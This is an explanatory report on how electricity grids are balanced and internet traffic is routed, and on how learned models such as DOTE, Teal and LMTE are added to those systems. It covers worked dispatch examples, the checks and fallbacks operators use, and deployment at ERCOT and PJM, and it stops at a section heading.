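# Dependence on machine-learned systems in electricity dispatch and internet routing, and the rising cost of removing them

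## How are grids balanced and internet traffic routed without learned models?

Electricity dispatch means continuously telling power plants, batteries and flexible consumers how much to produce or use, so that supply on a grid equals demand. Internet routing means choosing the paths that data takes from one computer to another. Both involve moving something across lines of limited capacity, and in both, conventional software has long made most of the minute-to-minute decisions. More recently, operators have begun to use learned models for parts of this work. These are programs whose behaviour comes from fitting them to data instead of from rules or equations that an engineer wrote. Operators may come to depend on such a model, meaning that they would perform markedly worse without it. Removing it then costs money, worsens service and adds risk. To judge these effects, one has to know how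 operators do the work without learned models.

### Keeping supply equal to demand

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so generators and batteries must supply power at the same moment consumers use it. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), a primer from the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, compares an interconnected grid to a single large machine. The generators turn in step, and their common speed sets the grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America. They speed up when supply exceeds demand and slow down when supply falls short. A lasting shortfall can permanently damage equipment and black out a whole grid, according to the US Department of Energy. As a last resort, the operator orders load shedding, in which utilities cut off some customers until demand matches the remaining supply.

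Grids lose a generator somewhere every day, as NERC notes, and most customers never notice. In the first seconds, the heavy spinning rotors of the remaining generators give up some of their energy of motion, which slows the fall in frequency without a decision by any person or program. Over the first minute, devices on the generators called governors add power when the speed drops, much like a car's cruise control. Governors stop the fall but do not bring the frequency back to 60 hertz. Central control does that over the next one to ten minutes, and operators then take from ten minutes to several hours to rebuild the reserves they have used. ERCOT's *Real-Time Market Operations* (2025), training material from the operator of the Texas grid, shows how small the margins are. Generators that have sold reserves for such events begin to respond at 59.983 hertz. Faster reserves act within a quarter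 of a second at 59.85 hertz, and at 59.70 hertz relays disconnect large consumers who have agreed to it, within half a second.

These automatic responses are there for surprises. Operators do most of the balancing by planning, in stages that get shorter and more precise.

A regional system operator starts planning a day ahead. According to FERC, the US federal energy regulator, it forecasts demand, takes offers from plant owners for each hour, and picks the cheapest mix that meets the forecast. Deciding which plants will run at all is called commitment, and it has to happen early because a large steam plant can need many hours to start. In a separate reliability step, ERCOT checks whether enough capacity will be running in the right places and orders more plants to start if not.

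On the day itself, ERCOT runs a program called security-constrained economic dispatch every five minutes. The program uses the plants' price offers, a list of power lines at risk of overload, and the maximum and minimum output that plants report every few seconds. From these limits, ERCOT calculates how far each plant can change its output in five minutes. The program then sets a target in megawatts for each plant, allocates reserves, and sets prices. People are still involved; for instance, idle reserve plants start only when an operator instructs them to.

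Demand changes between dispatch runs, so a second program, load frequency control, adjusts the plants' set points every four seconds to hold the grid at 60 hertz. It divides the correction proportionally among the plants that have sold this service, without taking price into account. Other operators call this automatic generation control.

Texas has one operator for its whole interconnected grid, so ERCOT can steer by frequency alone. The eastern and western grids of North America have many operators each, and every one of them needs to know how much of an imbalance is its own. NERC's measure for this is the area control error. Leaving aside small corrections for metering and clock time, it is

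area control error = (actual net export − scheduled net export) − 10 × B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

where B, a negative number in megawatts per 0.1 hertz, expresses how much help the area owes its neighbours when the frequency strays. In NERC's example an operator has bought 300 MW but 310 MW is flowing in, the frequency is 60.01 hertz and B is −50. The error is (−310 + 300) − 10 × (−50) × 0.01, or −5 MW. The operator should generate 5 MW more, even though the frequency is slightly high, because its own shortfall is larger than the help it owes. Anyone with the readings could do this sum on paper, which matters when the software fails.

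### The control room and the loss of any one element

The energy management system is the software that coordinates all this. It collects measurements from across the grid, typically every two to six seconds. Meters drift and drop out, so a state estimator fits the readings to a mathematical model of the network to produce the most consistent estimate of the power flows. Automatic generation control uses the same measurements, as does the security check, which covers events that might happen.

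Operators run a grid so that it would still work after losing a line, a transformer or a generator. Engineers call this the N-1 criterion, because any one of the grid's N elements may fail. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), the European Commission's rules for operating transmission grids, requires that after a failure within an operator's area, the elements still in service can cope with the new situation without breaching any security limit. Each operator keeps a list of failures to test, and a computer simulates each one. If every limit holds now and would hold after each listed failure, allowing for the countermeasures available, the grid is in its "normal state". If every limit holds now but the countermeasures would not suffice for some listed failure, the grid is in the "alert state", although customers would notice no difference. ERCOT does this kind of analysis before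 each five-minute dispatch run and passes the resulting line limits to the dispatch program.

### Optimal power flow

Underneath the dispatch program lies a mathematical problem, optimal power flow, which the French engineer Carpentier first formulated in 1962. Frank and Rebennack (2016), in *An introduction to optimal power flow*, set out its classic form. Each generator i has a cost Cᵢ that depends on its output Pᵢ, and the task is to

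minimise C₁(P₁) + C₂(P₂) + … + Cₙ(Pₙ)

subject to three sets of conditions:

- at every node of the grid, the power entering the network equals generation minus consumption at that node, both for real power (which does the work) and for reactive power (which sustains the voltage);
- every generator stays between its minimum and maximum output;
- the voltage at every node stays within bounds.

Later versions of the problem add a limit on the current in each line. The balance conditions make the problem hard. An operator cannot send power down a chosen line, because power divides among all the available lines according to their electrical properties, and the equations that describe this are nonlinear in the voltages. Around 2012, FERC wrote that half a century of work had still not produced a fast and robust way to solve the full problem, and that a good one could save tens of billions of dollars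 a year. Operators instead solve approximations yearly for planning, daily for commitment, and every five minutes for dispatch. Many of these approximations treat the flow on a line as a weighted sum of the plants' outputs, with fixed weights called shift factors.

In a simple example, a city draws 300 MW from two plants. Power from Plant A costs 20 per megawatt-hour but reaches the city over a line that can carry only 200 MW. Plant B is in the city, and its power costs 50 per megawatt-hour. Either plant could generate the full 300 MW. The solver minimises 20A + 50B, where A and B are the plants' outputs in megawatts, subject to A + B = 300 and A ≤ 200.

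Without the line limit, A would supply all 300 MW at a cost of 300 × 20 = 6,000 per hour. With the limit, A supplies 200 MW and B supplies 100 MW, at a cost of 4,000 + 5,000 = 9,000 per hour, so the limit adds 3,000 per hour. It also means that one more megawatt-hour costs 50 in the city but 20 at plant A. Local electricity prices reflect such differences.

The N-1 criterion can raise the cost further. Suppose the 200 MW line consists of two 100 MW circuits. If one fails, the other can carry only 100 MW, so A may send no more than 100 MW even when both are working, unless the operator has a countermeasure that can relieve the overload quickly enough. With A limited to 100 MW, the cost rises to 2,000 + 10,000 = 12,000 per hour, which the operator pays even in hours when neither circuit fails.

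Only B can serve the last 100 MW, so its owner could ask for 500 instead of 50. ERCOT limits this market power automatically by running its dispatch program twice in each five-minute cycle. The first run produces a reference price, and the second caps such offers at that price or a preset ceiling, whichever is higher.

### Routing between networks and inside them

The internet has no system operator. It consists of tens of thousands of networks, run by telephone companies, cloud providers, universities and others, which exchange routes using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Each network announces to its neighbours the blocks of addresses it can reach. A neighbour that accepts the announcement may pass it on after adding its own identifying number to the list of networks along the path. A router that receives several routes to the same addresses first chooses the one its operator has ranked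 highest, often for commercial reasons. For example, a route through a paying customer usually ranks above one through a supplier who charges. If routes rank equally, the router normally chooses the one that crosses the fewest networks, then applies further tie-breaks if needed. Routers prevent loops by discarding any route that already lists their own network. When a link fails, the affected networks withdraw their routes and their neighbours switch to others.

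BGP keeps addresses reachable but does not spread traffic across links according to load. Its standard announcements carry no information about how full any link is, and no party computes the best routes for the internet as a whole.

Within a single network, routers usually send traffic along the shortest path. Engineers assign each link a weight, routers exchange information about which links are up, and each router computes the path with the lowest total weight to every destination. Routers recompute these paths automatically after a failure, but the calculation doesn't account for load unless an engineer changes the weights.

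Traffic engineering means choosing how to divide traffic among paths, and it is possible inside one operator's network because a single party can see all the links and instruct all the routers. Unlike a grid operator, a network operator can choose which links to use, because data goes where the routers' tables send it. *A Deep Learning Perspective on Network Routing* (Perry, Frujeri and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard formulation. Each pair of source and destination has a demand and a set of permitted paths, and the operator chooses what fraction of the demand to send down each path. A link's utilisation is the total traffic crossing it divided by its capacity. A common goal is to minimise the utilisation of the busiest link. This leaves headroom for failures and sudden peaks, and it saves money because operators typically buy more capacity once the busiest link passes some threshold.

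Suppose two sites exchange 12 gigabits per second (Gb/s) of traffic and are joined by two 10 Gb/s links, one slightly shorter than the other. Shortest-path routing alone sends all the traffic to the shorter link, which can carry only 10 Gb/s. Its queue fills and the router discards the other 2 Gb/s, while the longer link is unused. Traffic engineering instead sends a fraction x of the traffic over the shorter link, chosen to minimise the larger of the two links' loads, 12x/10 and 12(1 − x)/10. The best value is x = 1/2, which puts 6 Gb/s on each link, so both are 60% full and no traffic is lost.

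Perry and colleagues (2023) described the state of the art at large operators as a central program that solved an optimisation problem every few minutes and reset how traffic was divided among paths. LinkedIn uses a faster controller for the network that joins its data centres, which Kumar and Abdul describe in a presentation, *Software Defined Backbone* (2025). The controller estimates traffic from a sample of one packet in a thousand and recomputes the paths every 10 seconds, or immediately when a link changes state. It looks for paths with enough free bandwidth, considers urgent traffic first, and weights the alternatives by their available capacity. Kumar and Abdul report that the network can now use up to 95% of its total capacity.

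The weak point of these methods is the demand estimate, because an operator has to fix the splits before the traffic arrives. Perry and colleagues found that, on Microsoft's network, traffic to and from customers could exceed a hundred times its average for extended periods and was much harder to predict than traffic between the company's own data centres. Kumar and Abdul report, as one of the lessons they learned, that the traffic their controller allots differs from the traffic that actually flows. Grid operators have the same difficulty predicting the next day's demand and, increasingly, its wind and sun.

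### What takes over when the software fails

When automatic generation control fails on the grid, operators adjust generation by hand. *Standard BAL-005-0b*, an older version of NERC's reliability rule on the subject, required them to do this to keep power exchanges with neighbouring systems on schedule. Generators' governors keep working in the meantime because each responds to the frequency at its own generator and needs no signal from the control room. If manual control cannot keep up, load shedding is the remaining option.

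That rule covers only the loop that runs every few seconds. A dispatcher can solve the 300 MW case in her head. She can also balance a real grid by hand, with its hundreds of plants and long list of possible failures, though probably with wider safety margins and at a higher cost. She is unlikely to find the cheapest safe dispatch.

The fallback for traffic engineering is shortest-path routing. LinkedIn's traffic reverts to the shortest paths when its central controller fails, and engineers can also switch the controller off in an emergency with what Kumar and Abdul call "a big red button". In the two-link case, switching it off loses 2 Gb/s of traffic, and more as demand grows. To limit the harm, LinkedIn marks traffic by priority so that routers discard the least important first.

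Shortest-path routing, the fallback for internet traffic, runs on the routers all the time, underneath the controller, so a fault in it would probably show up in ordinary operation. LinkedIn's controller even takes its map of the network from the same routing protocol. Manual control, the fallback for a grid, depends instead on people knowing what to do, and so on how recently and how well they have practiced.

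### Four degrees of automation

Nothing described so far involves a learned model. Texas sets the output of its power plants every five minutes, and LinkedIn its traffic every 10 seconds, with programs that engineers wrote line by line. Most manual control was automated long ago, so machine learning is being added to existing automation. What it adds depends on where in the chain the learned model sits, and it helps to distinguish four arrangements.

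A solver working without a learned model computes the power plant schedule, or the split of traffic across routes, from an explicitly stated problem. Its inputs may be wrong, but an engineer can check the answer against the stated limits and explain it, for example by saying that plant B is running because the transmission line from plant A is full.

With a **learned forecast**, a model predicts demand and the solver decides how to meet it. In the grid example, the model supplies the figure of 300 MW. If it predicts 280 MW instead, the solver schedules B for 80 MW rather than 100, and frequency control has to make up the missing 20. The schedule still respects the 200 MW limit, because the solver enforces it whatever the forecast. Perry and colleagues point out a subtler problem. Engineers usually train a forecaster to make its average error small, which treats all errors alike, but an error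 about traffic that is hard to fit onto the network does far more damage than an error of the same size elsewhere.

With a **learned answer**, the model itself produces the schedule or the split. Perry and colleagues' system takes recent traffic, such as the last hour's, and directly outputs the fraction to send along each path, with no separate forecast and no solver in live use. In the grid example, such a model would return "200 from A, 100 from B". It might also return 210 from A, and unless its designers had built in the limit, only a separate check would catch the overload. It therefore matters a great deal whether a solver checks or corrects the model's answer, or the model replaces the solver entirely.

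The last arrangement is a **language-model agent**, a program built around a model trained on large amounts of text and connected to other software. It could read alarms and operating procedures, run the solver with different inputs, and either advise the person on duty or issue commands itself. Its task has no fixed form, unlike that of a forecaster, which returns a number, or a learned dispatcher, which returns a schedule. An agent may recommend opening a circuit breaker and give reasons that sound right even when they are wrong.

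Each arrangement also requires a different replacement if the model is removed. If the model supplies a forecast, the operator needs another forecast, perhaps a cruder one, and the solver runs as before. If the model computes the solution itself, the operator needs a working solver with current data and enough computing time to finish before the next interval. If an agent handles alarms and procedures, the operator needs people who can still do that work themselves.

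## How does a learned model do the work of a dispatcher or a traffic controller?

A learned model for dispatch or routing is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers give it examples and score its output with another formula, the loss, which is high when the output is bad. A training program then adjusts the parameters a little at a time to lower the loss. In live use the parameters usually stay fixed, and the model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic on every input, so it is fast and takes about as long on hard inputs as on easy ones. A solver, by contrast, searches until it can show that its answer is good enough, which can take a long time.

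The choice of loss matters a great deal, because training improves whatever the loss measures and may neglect everything else.

### Forecasting demand, wind and sun

A demand forecaster takes in recent consumption, the weather forecast, the hour and the day of the week, and returns the expected megawatts for each coming interval. Training reduces the gap between its forecasts and what consumers used. Forecasters for wind and solar power work the same way, with wind speed or cloud cover as the main input. Wind power is especially hard to forecast because the power in moving air grows with the cube of its speed. While a turbine runs below full output, a wind speed forecast that is 10% too high can make the power forecast about a third too high (1.1³ ≈ 1.33).

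Operators also want to know how wrong a forecast might be, so that they can hold enough reserve. Engineers can train a model to estimate this by penalizing errors in one direction more than the other. To get a figure that demand will exceed only one time in ten, they set a penalty of 0.9 for each megawatt the forecast is too low and 0.1 for each megawatt it is too high. If demand turns out to be 300 MW, a forecast of 280 MW gets a penalty of 18 and a forecast of 320 MW gets a penalty of 2. Training to reduce the penalty therefore pushes the forecast up until it is too low only about a tenth of the time.

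Forecasting is the most established of these uses. Cremer, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks*, surveyed about 110 people from system operators, utilities, vendors and universities. Of these, 48% said learned forecasting was already in use, compared with 5 to 9% for each of the other uses in the survey, such as risk assessment and grid monitoring. One likely reason is that the solver still enforces the limits when it uses a learned forecast. Forecasts are also easy to check because the operator has the meter readings by the next day.

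### Learning the dispatch itself

In learned optimal power flow, engineers train a model to reproduce a solver's answers. They collect thousands of past or simulated grid conditions, each listing the demand at every node, the available wind, the plants' offers and any lines out of service, and run the solver on each. The model takes these conditions as input and returns a power output for every generator, and often the voltages too. Training typically minimizes the squared difference between the model's dispatch and the solver's, sometimes with a penalty for breaking limits. The slow calculations are done before the model is put to use, so operators don't have to wait for them.

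A learned model can fail when demand falls outside the range in its training data. In the two-plant example, plant A is cheap but sits behind a 200 MW line, so the best dispatch for a demand of D megawatts takes the smaller of D and 200 from A, and the rest from B. If demand is between 250 and 350 MW in every training example, a simple model could fit them all exactly with the rule "200 from A, D − 200 from B". When demand falls to 150 MW on a mild night, that rule assigns plant B an impossible −50 MW. A larger model might fail less absurdly, but its training data would also contain no example in which A should produce less than 200 MW.

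Equipment changes cause the same problem. If one of the line's two 100 MW circuits is out for repair, the line can carry only 100 MW, but a model that saw no outages in training may keep sending 200 MW. The solver needs only the new limit to account for the outage.

Cremer and colleagues suggest that a model may only need to sort grid states into classes, without predicting every power flow. Such a model could select the conditions that need a full security simulation. The dangerous mistake is to leave out a condition that needed one.

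### Repair steps

A model's answer is usually a little off even in familiar conditions. Say it returns 206 MW from A and 97 MW from B when demand is 300 MW. That is 3 MW too much in total and 6 MW too much for the line. A repair step looks for the nearest dispatch that meets the conditions:

minimise (A − 206)² + (B − 97)², subject to A + B = 300 and A ≤ 200

Cutting each plant's output by 1.5 MW restores the balance but leaves 204.5 MW on the line. Moving 4.5 MW from A to B then brings A to 200 MW and B to 100 MW, which is allowed.

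A model's proposed dispatch is harder to correct for a real grid because the grid's balance equations are nonlinear. In one common design, the model predicts only some of the quantities, such as most generators' outputs and voltages, and a conventional power-flow calculation works out the rest. When that calculation succeeds, supply and demand balance, but a line may still be over its limit, which requires a further correction. Finding the nearest allowed dispatch exactly is itself an optimisation problem, so guaranteeing an allowed dispatch uses up some of the time the model saved.

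A repaired dispatch can also cost more than necessary. With 190 MW from A and 110 MW from B, the example grid breaks no limit, yet the hour costs 9,300 instead of 9,000. To notice this, an operator needs a lower bound on the cost, which can be calculated from two prices. An extra megawatt-hour is worth 50 in the city, and each extra megawatt of room on the line would save 30. No allowed dispatch can therefore cost less than 300 × 50 − 200 × 30 = 9,000, so the proposal costs at most 300 more than the cheapest one. An operator who has both prices can do this calculation without solving the problem again. For the full nonlinear problem, tight bounds are much harder to find.

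### Plant schedules, switches and general grid models

Commitment is the day-ahead choice of which plants will run. For a hundred plants over 24 hours, it involves 2,400 yes-or-no decisions and therefore 2²⁴⁰⁰ possible schedules, most of which a solver has to rule out in large groups. But many days resemble earlier ones, so a model can learn from past schedules. It uses the forecasts and offers to estimate the probability that each plant should run in each hour.

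The solver can use this prediction as a starting point and improve on it. A bad prediction then only slows the process down, because the solver still enforces every limit and measures how far its schedule might be from the cheapest one. A more aggressive design fixes the model's most confident predictions in place, which leaves the solver a smaller problem. This saves more time, but if a plant is wrongly fixed as "off", the solver can't turn it on, and the remaining plants may be unable to meet demand.

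Operators can also relieve an overloaded line by opening or closing circuit breakers, which changes how power divides among the lines. The number of combinations is again enormous, and there are few known best answers for a model to copy. Reinforcement learning doesn't need them. A program takes in line flows and breaker positions and returns a switching action. It tries actions in a simulated grid, earns a reward for each interval in which the lines stay within their limits, and gradually favours the actions that earned more. Cremer and colleagues recommend starting with clean synthetic data in a controlled environment such as Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French transmission operator RTE, so that engineers can rule out poor data as the cause if the model does badly. Before operators use a proposed action on the real grid, a power-flow simulation can test whether it is safe,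 but not whether another action would have been better.

These models each serve one task and usually one grid. Grid foundation models, which research groups have been developing in 2025 and 2026, are meant to be more general. Typically, engineers simulate a very large number of states across many grids, hide some of the voltages or flows, and train the model to fill them in. They then adapt it to a particular task with a smaller set of examples. Researchers hope such a model will need less retraining when a grid changes. But a model that fills in flows accurately on average can still exceed a line's limit, so its answers need the same repairs and checks.

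### DOTE: from past traffic to a routing split

DOTE, the learned router that Perry and colleagues built, uses the last 12 traffic tables, each listing the demand between every pair of sites, to decide how to split traffic among paths. To score a split, the training program calculates how full the busiest link would have been under the traffic that actually came next. DOTE learns from these scores rather than by copying a solver, so training requires only a record of past traffic and a map of the network.

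A small example in the DOTE paper shows why its method can beat a forecast. Sites A and B both send traffic to D, either directly or through C, and every link has a capacity of 1. Half the time A sends 5/3 and B sends 5/6, and the other half the amounts are swapped. A forecaster trained on squared error predicts the average, 5/4 for each, which never occurs. The best split for that forecast sends two thirds of the traffic directly. When A sends 5/3, this split puts 10/9 on its direct link, 11% over capacity. Sending 60% directly avoids the overload. A's direct link then carries exactly 1, and so does the link from C to D, which takes 0.4 × (5/3 + 5/6). DOTE's training arrives at 60% because it scores each split on traffic that occurred.

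The training works well partly because the average load on the busiest link is a convex function of the split. Its graph is shaped like a bowl, so a program that keeps moving downhill doesn't get stuck above the lowest point. Perry and colleagues prove that an idealised version, with unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, comes arbitrarily close to the lowest possible average load. The proof assumes that live traffic follows the same statistical pattern as the training traffic.

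DOTE was trained on the earlier three quarters of each traffic record and tested on the rest. Compared with the other methods, it improved the load on the busiest link by up to 25% in the median case and 170% at the 99th percentile. Its results were close to those of a hypothetical planner that knows future traffic, and on two research networks they stayed within a few percent of that planner's, on average, for weeks without retraining. Speed was a smaller benefit, because operators make this decision only every few minutes. On Microsoft's network, DOTE took 0.2 seconds and a solver took 1 second.

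This version of DOTE can overload a link. For operators who want to carry as much traffic as possible within fixed link capacities, Perry and colleagues added a cap on the traffic each path can carry. A final step divides all the caps by the same number, just large enough that the caps of the paths crossing any link add up to no more than that link's capacity. This prevents overloads even when traffic is unlike the training data, but the network does not carry traffic above a cap.

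### Teal: speed on large networks

A solver that takes one second on Microsoft's network can take hours on a bigger one. *Towards AI/ML-Driven Network Traffic Engineering* (Alam, Kolar and Thottan, 2024) mentions a network of about 2,000 nodes and 3 million flows whose exact formulation has over 25 billion constraints. In tests reported in *TEAL* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2022), a commercial solver ran only 3.8 times faster with 16 processor threads than with one, because much of its search has to happen in sequence.

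Teal takes as input the current traffic demands and the capacity of each link, and a graphics processor can run its steps for thousands of paths at once. A graph neural network keeps a short list of numbers for every link and every path. Over several rounds, it updates each path's numbers from those of its links, and each link's numbers from those of the paths that cross it, so a path's numbers come to reflect the competition for capacity along its route. A small policy network then uses the numbers for all the paths between two sites to decide what share of the traffic each path carries. Teal uses the same policy network for every pair of sites, so the policy network doesn't grow with the number of sites.

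Teal chooses each pair's split separately, so several pairs may send too much traffic over the same link. To reduce this, Xu and colleagues reward each split during training according to the traffic that the whole network carries. Teal then repairs the splits with ADMM, an established optimisation method that breaks a large problem into small pieces and brings their answers into agreement over repeated rounds, of which Teal runs two to five. The repair reduces overloads but may not remove them all, and the network drops any traffic that still doesn't fit. Without the repair, Teal carried 2 to 2.5% less of the demand.

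On Kdl, a test network of 754 nodes, Teal computed routes in 0.95 seconds, 616 times faster than the full solver. Its answer fell 4.8% short of the optimum when Xu and colleagues ignored computing time. With computing time included, the network carried 90.6% of the demand using Teal and 87.2% using the solver, which took over 585 seconds in a 300-second cycle and so left the network running on outdated routes. On a network of 1,739 nodes, Teal took 0.97 seconds and the solver took up to five and a half hours.

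These comparisons make the model look more necessary than it is. Xu and colleagues also tested a simple shortcut. It solves the problem exactly for the largest tenth of the demands, which account for 88.4% of the traffic, and sends the rest along shortest paths. On Kdl, the shortcut took about 26 seconds and carried slightly more traffic than Teal. On the larger network, it took 191 seconds on average, within the five-minute cycle, and carried 6% less than Teal. It beat Teal by 2.3% when the researchers made the traffic fluctuate far more than it had in Teal's training data.

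### Sudden bursts and changing networks

Traffic can also surge faster than the routing cycle can respond. The usual protection is to spread all traffic over several paths, which makes routing worse when traffic is normal. *FIGRET* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) keeps DOTE's approach but adds a loss term that penalises splits in which a burst would put a heavy load on one path. The penalty is larger for pairs of sites whose traffic has varied a lot in the past.

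They illustrate the trade-off with three sites joined by links of capacity 2, where each pair normally exchanges 1 unit and a burst raises one pair to 4:

| Routing | Busiest link, normal traffic | Burst between B and C | Burst between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything direct | 50% | 200% | 200% |
| Every pair split equally over two paths | 75% | 150% | 150% |
| Only B–C split | 69% | 125% | 219% |

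Splitting only the B–C traffic gives the best protection of the three options if only B–C bursts, but the worst if A–B bursts instead. FIGRET takes a similar risk by using past traffic to choose which pairs to protect. On two networks with bursty traffic, it had 41% and 53.9% fewer severe congestion events than DOTE. Compared with a scheme that Google uses in its data centres, FIGRET lowered the average load on the busiest link by 9 to 34% and computed its answers 35 to 1,800 times faster.

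DOTE and FIGRET both assume that the network itself stays the same. A new site or path changes the number of inputs and outputs, so the trained model immediately becomes unusable. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Geminet* that a working network can change this way tens of times in a few weeks, and that the operator must return to a slower solver during each retraining.

Geminet avoids this problem by learning only one small step of an optimisation procedure, which it repeats a fixed number of times. Each link has a number called a price. At each step, a small neural network uses the link's load, capacity and current price to calculate how much to change the price, and traffic shifts towards paths with lower prices. Because the step doesn't depend on a particular network map, it still works after a link appears or disappears.

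Liu and colleagues tested Geminet on a version of GÉANT, a European research network, whose layout kept changing. With Geminet, the busiest link was on average 12% fuller than under the solver's optimum, and 28% fuller at the 99th percentile. On the Kdl network, Geminet was over a hundred times faster than the solver. It did noticeably worse on networks built very differently from the one it was trained on, and Liu and colleagues have no proof that its repeated steps always settle on a good answer. Its flexibility also has a drawback, since DOTE and FIGRET did better when link capacities stayed fixed and traffic was uncertain.

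### LMTE: a language model inside the router

*LMTE*, by Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), puts part of a pre-trained language model in the middle of a routing system. Small neural networks trained for the purpose convert the traffic history and the network map into lists of numbers like those the language model normally gets from words. A written prompt adds context, such as that a certain link is down. Another small neural network turns the language model's output into traffic splits. Training leaves the language model's parameters unchanged and adjusts only the parts around it, using the load on the busiest link as the loss. LMTE doesn't write text or operate other software, so it belongs with DOTE rather than with the language-model agents that read alarms and procedures.

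On two networks of 158 and 197 nodes, both with synthetic traffic, LMTE kept the busiest link on average 8 to 15% less full than the best competing method did, and it ran 10 to 100 times faster than a solver. The solver had to work from a forecast in these tests, so the results do not show that LMTE beats a true optimum. Old training data also reduced LMTE's performance less than FIGRET's, by 15.3% against 20.8% when both were trained only on the first quarter of the GÉANT record.

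The theoretical case is weaker than these results. Yuan and colleagues prove that a language model exists which could imitate the steps of an optimisation procedure, but not that training will find it. They also call traffic engineering NP-hard, meaning roughly that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. That is true if each flow must stay on a single path, but LMTE can split traffic across paths in any proportion. When demands are known, this makes the task a linear program, which can be very large but is not NP-hard.

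### Faster solvers without learning

Solvers have improved as well. *Near-optimal Online Traffic Engineering* (Ghavidel, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) divides the calculation among the routers. Each router chooses how to split its own traffic, and a coordinator combines the results and sends back signals that discourage use of crowded links. The routers adjust, and the cycle repeats until the answer is within 1% of the optimum. The method is ADMM, which Teal uses only for a few rounds of repair. When traffic changes, the solver starts from the previous answer, which is usually close to the new one.

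On an emulated network the size of Kdl, with demands changing every 20 seconds, this solver usually took only a few seconds. It sometimes failed to finish before the next change, and after some link failures it took 30 to 40 seconds. Each router needed only two processor cores and 2 gigabytes of memory for its share of the work. The traffic was synthetic, and the system doesn't yet handle priorities between kinds of traffic. Ghavidel and colleagues did not compare the solver directly with learned methods, because they had no models trained for their networks.

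Speed alone is therefore a weaker reason to use a learned model on a 750-node network than it was in 2022. Whether this is also true at 1,700 nodes is still unknown. DOTE was originally designed for traffic that nobody can forecast, so it chooses a split in advance that should still work after the traffic changes. The new solver doesn't address that problem, because it reacts quickly but only after the change.

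### Which answers can an operator check in time?

A solver's answer comes with reasons and with prices that show how much each reason matters, such as the 30 per megawatt of line capacity in the two-plant example. Most learned models offer nothing comparable. Geminet comes closest, because an engineer can read its link prices, and in tests it tended to raise the price of links that were nearly as full as the busiest one. Yuan and colleagues describe LMTE as interpretable because its translation step associates network data more with words like "Link" than with words like "Piano", but an operator can't use that association to understand why a particular split is right.

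An operator can check whether a model's answer stays within limits even if the model gives no reasons for it. In a network, the operator adds up the planned traffic on every link. In a grid, the operator runs one power-flow calculation, plus one for each failure on the N-1 list. Finding out whether a far better answer exists is much harder and usually requires a solver.

An operator can check a learned model against a solver if the solver can finish the same problem before the next decision is due. This is possible with DOTE on Microsoft's network, where the solver needs one second and the operator has minutes. The operator can run both, compare their results, and switch to the solver at any interval. Both have to act before the traffic arrives, so when they disagree, the operator can tell which was better only after seeing the traffic.

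An operator who uses a model because no solver is fast enough can't check its answers against a solver's in time. This is true of Teal on the Kdl network if the full solver is the only alternative. The operator would see an overloaded link, but not that a better split could have carried another 4.8% of the traffic. If the model failed, no solver could take over in time. Xu and colleagues suggest running another method alongside Teal, such as their shortcut for the largest demands, and switching to it if it consistently does better. The operator would then have a fallback, but only if the second method was already set up and kept running.

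An operator can check a model that imitates today's simplified five-minute electricity dispatch, because the existing solver finishes within the interval. The operator may not be able to check a model meant to find the cheapest solution to the full nonlinear problem in the same five minutes. The operator could still test its limits, and could go back to the simplified dispatch if the old program still worked.

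A speed-up can also change from one kind to the other without any change to the model. Xu and colleagues write that new sites have made cloud networks about ten times larger, and solving time grows faster than the network does. An operator might install a model when the solver needs one second and still be using the model when the solver needs ten minutes. Faster solvers counteract this, but only for operators who install them.

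## Where are learned models in use today, and how much do they decide?

The learned dispatchers and routers described so far have mostly run on recorded or simulated data. In live operation, grid operators use learned models mainly for forecasting, while solvers still calculate the dispatch. At least one operator now also uses language-model agents to review maintenance plans before they reach the control room. Telecom companies claim far more autonomy, but mostly for finding and repairing faults rather than for splitting traffic among paths.

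This section calls a model "live" if staff or software use its output in everyday work, a "pilot" if a limited group is trying it out, and "research" if it runs only on past or simulated data. Most of the evidence comes from operators describing their own projects or from companies that sell the tools, so failures are probably underreported. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia, is an exception. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes several projects that PJM dropped and explains why.

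### Learned forecasts

In the survey by Cremer and colleagues, published in 2024, 48% of respondents said learned forecasting was already in use. The responses were probably collected in late 2022 and early 2023. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of work by CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, describes a survey from that period of 109 participants, including 58 system operators, in 26 countries. This is very likely the same survey, because the two are almost the same size and Cremer and his co-author Kelly both belonged to the CIGRE working group.

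The 48% also counts people, so it doesn't show what share of any grid's forecast comes from a learned model. Other industry-wide statements are even vaguer. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), citing a 2024 NERC white paper, reports that adoption ranges from minimal to full integration.

ERCOT reports using two learned forecasters in live operation. One predicts how much energy the grid's batteries hold, and the other predicts the consumption of large flexible loads, which are big customers that can change their use at short notice. Both forecast the next two hours in five-minute steps, and the next day and week in hourly steps. Each morning, ERCOT trains seven fairly simple models on the previous ten days of data and averages their forecasts. Ten days of data is enough to keep up with the fast-growing battery fleet but will rarely include a severe storm, so ERCOT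 adds a forecast from a neural network for some extreme weather.

In a typical week, the battery forecast was off by 6.2% on average, or 619 megawatt-hours. The forecast for large flexible loads was off by 6.6%, or 185 megawatts, but its average error rose to 16% between 4 and 7 p.m., when solar power is fading. That error of 449 megawatts is roughly the output of a mid-sized power plant.

A demand forecast that goes straight into the dispatch program changes the schedule without anyone approving the number first. ERCOT's two tools appear to have less influence, because ERCOT describes them as part of an internal website where staff look for problems in the market and mentions no connection to the dispatch program.

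In 2019, PJM set up a team of volunteers to try machine learning alongside their normal jobs. They built a model to predict net interchange, the power PJM exchanges with its neighbours, and it did exceptionally well on some connections. PJM planned to put the model into live use but ended the project because, according to Walter and colleagues, no one had time to evaluate and maintain it.

Maintaining a forecaster is a burden because it becomes less accurate when consumers change their habits. During the pandemic restrictions of March to May 2020, PJM's weekday peak demand was on average 10.4% lower. A change that sudden is easy to notice, but Walter and colleagues worry more about a gradual decline in accuracy, which makes it hard to tell when staff should retrain the model or switch to a backup.

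### Learned dispatch and other learned answers

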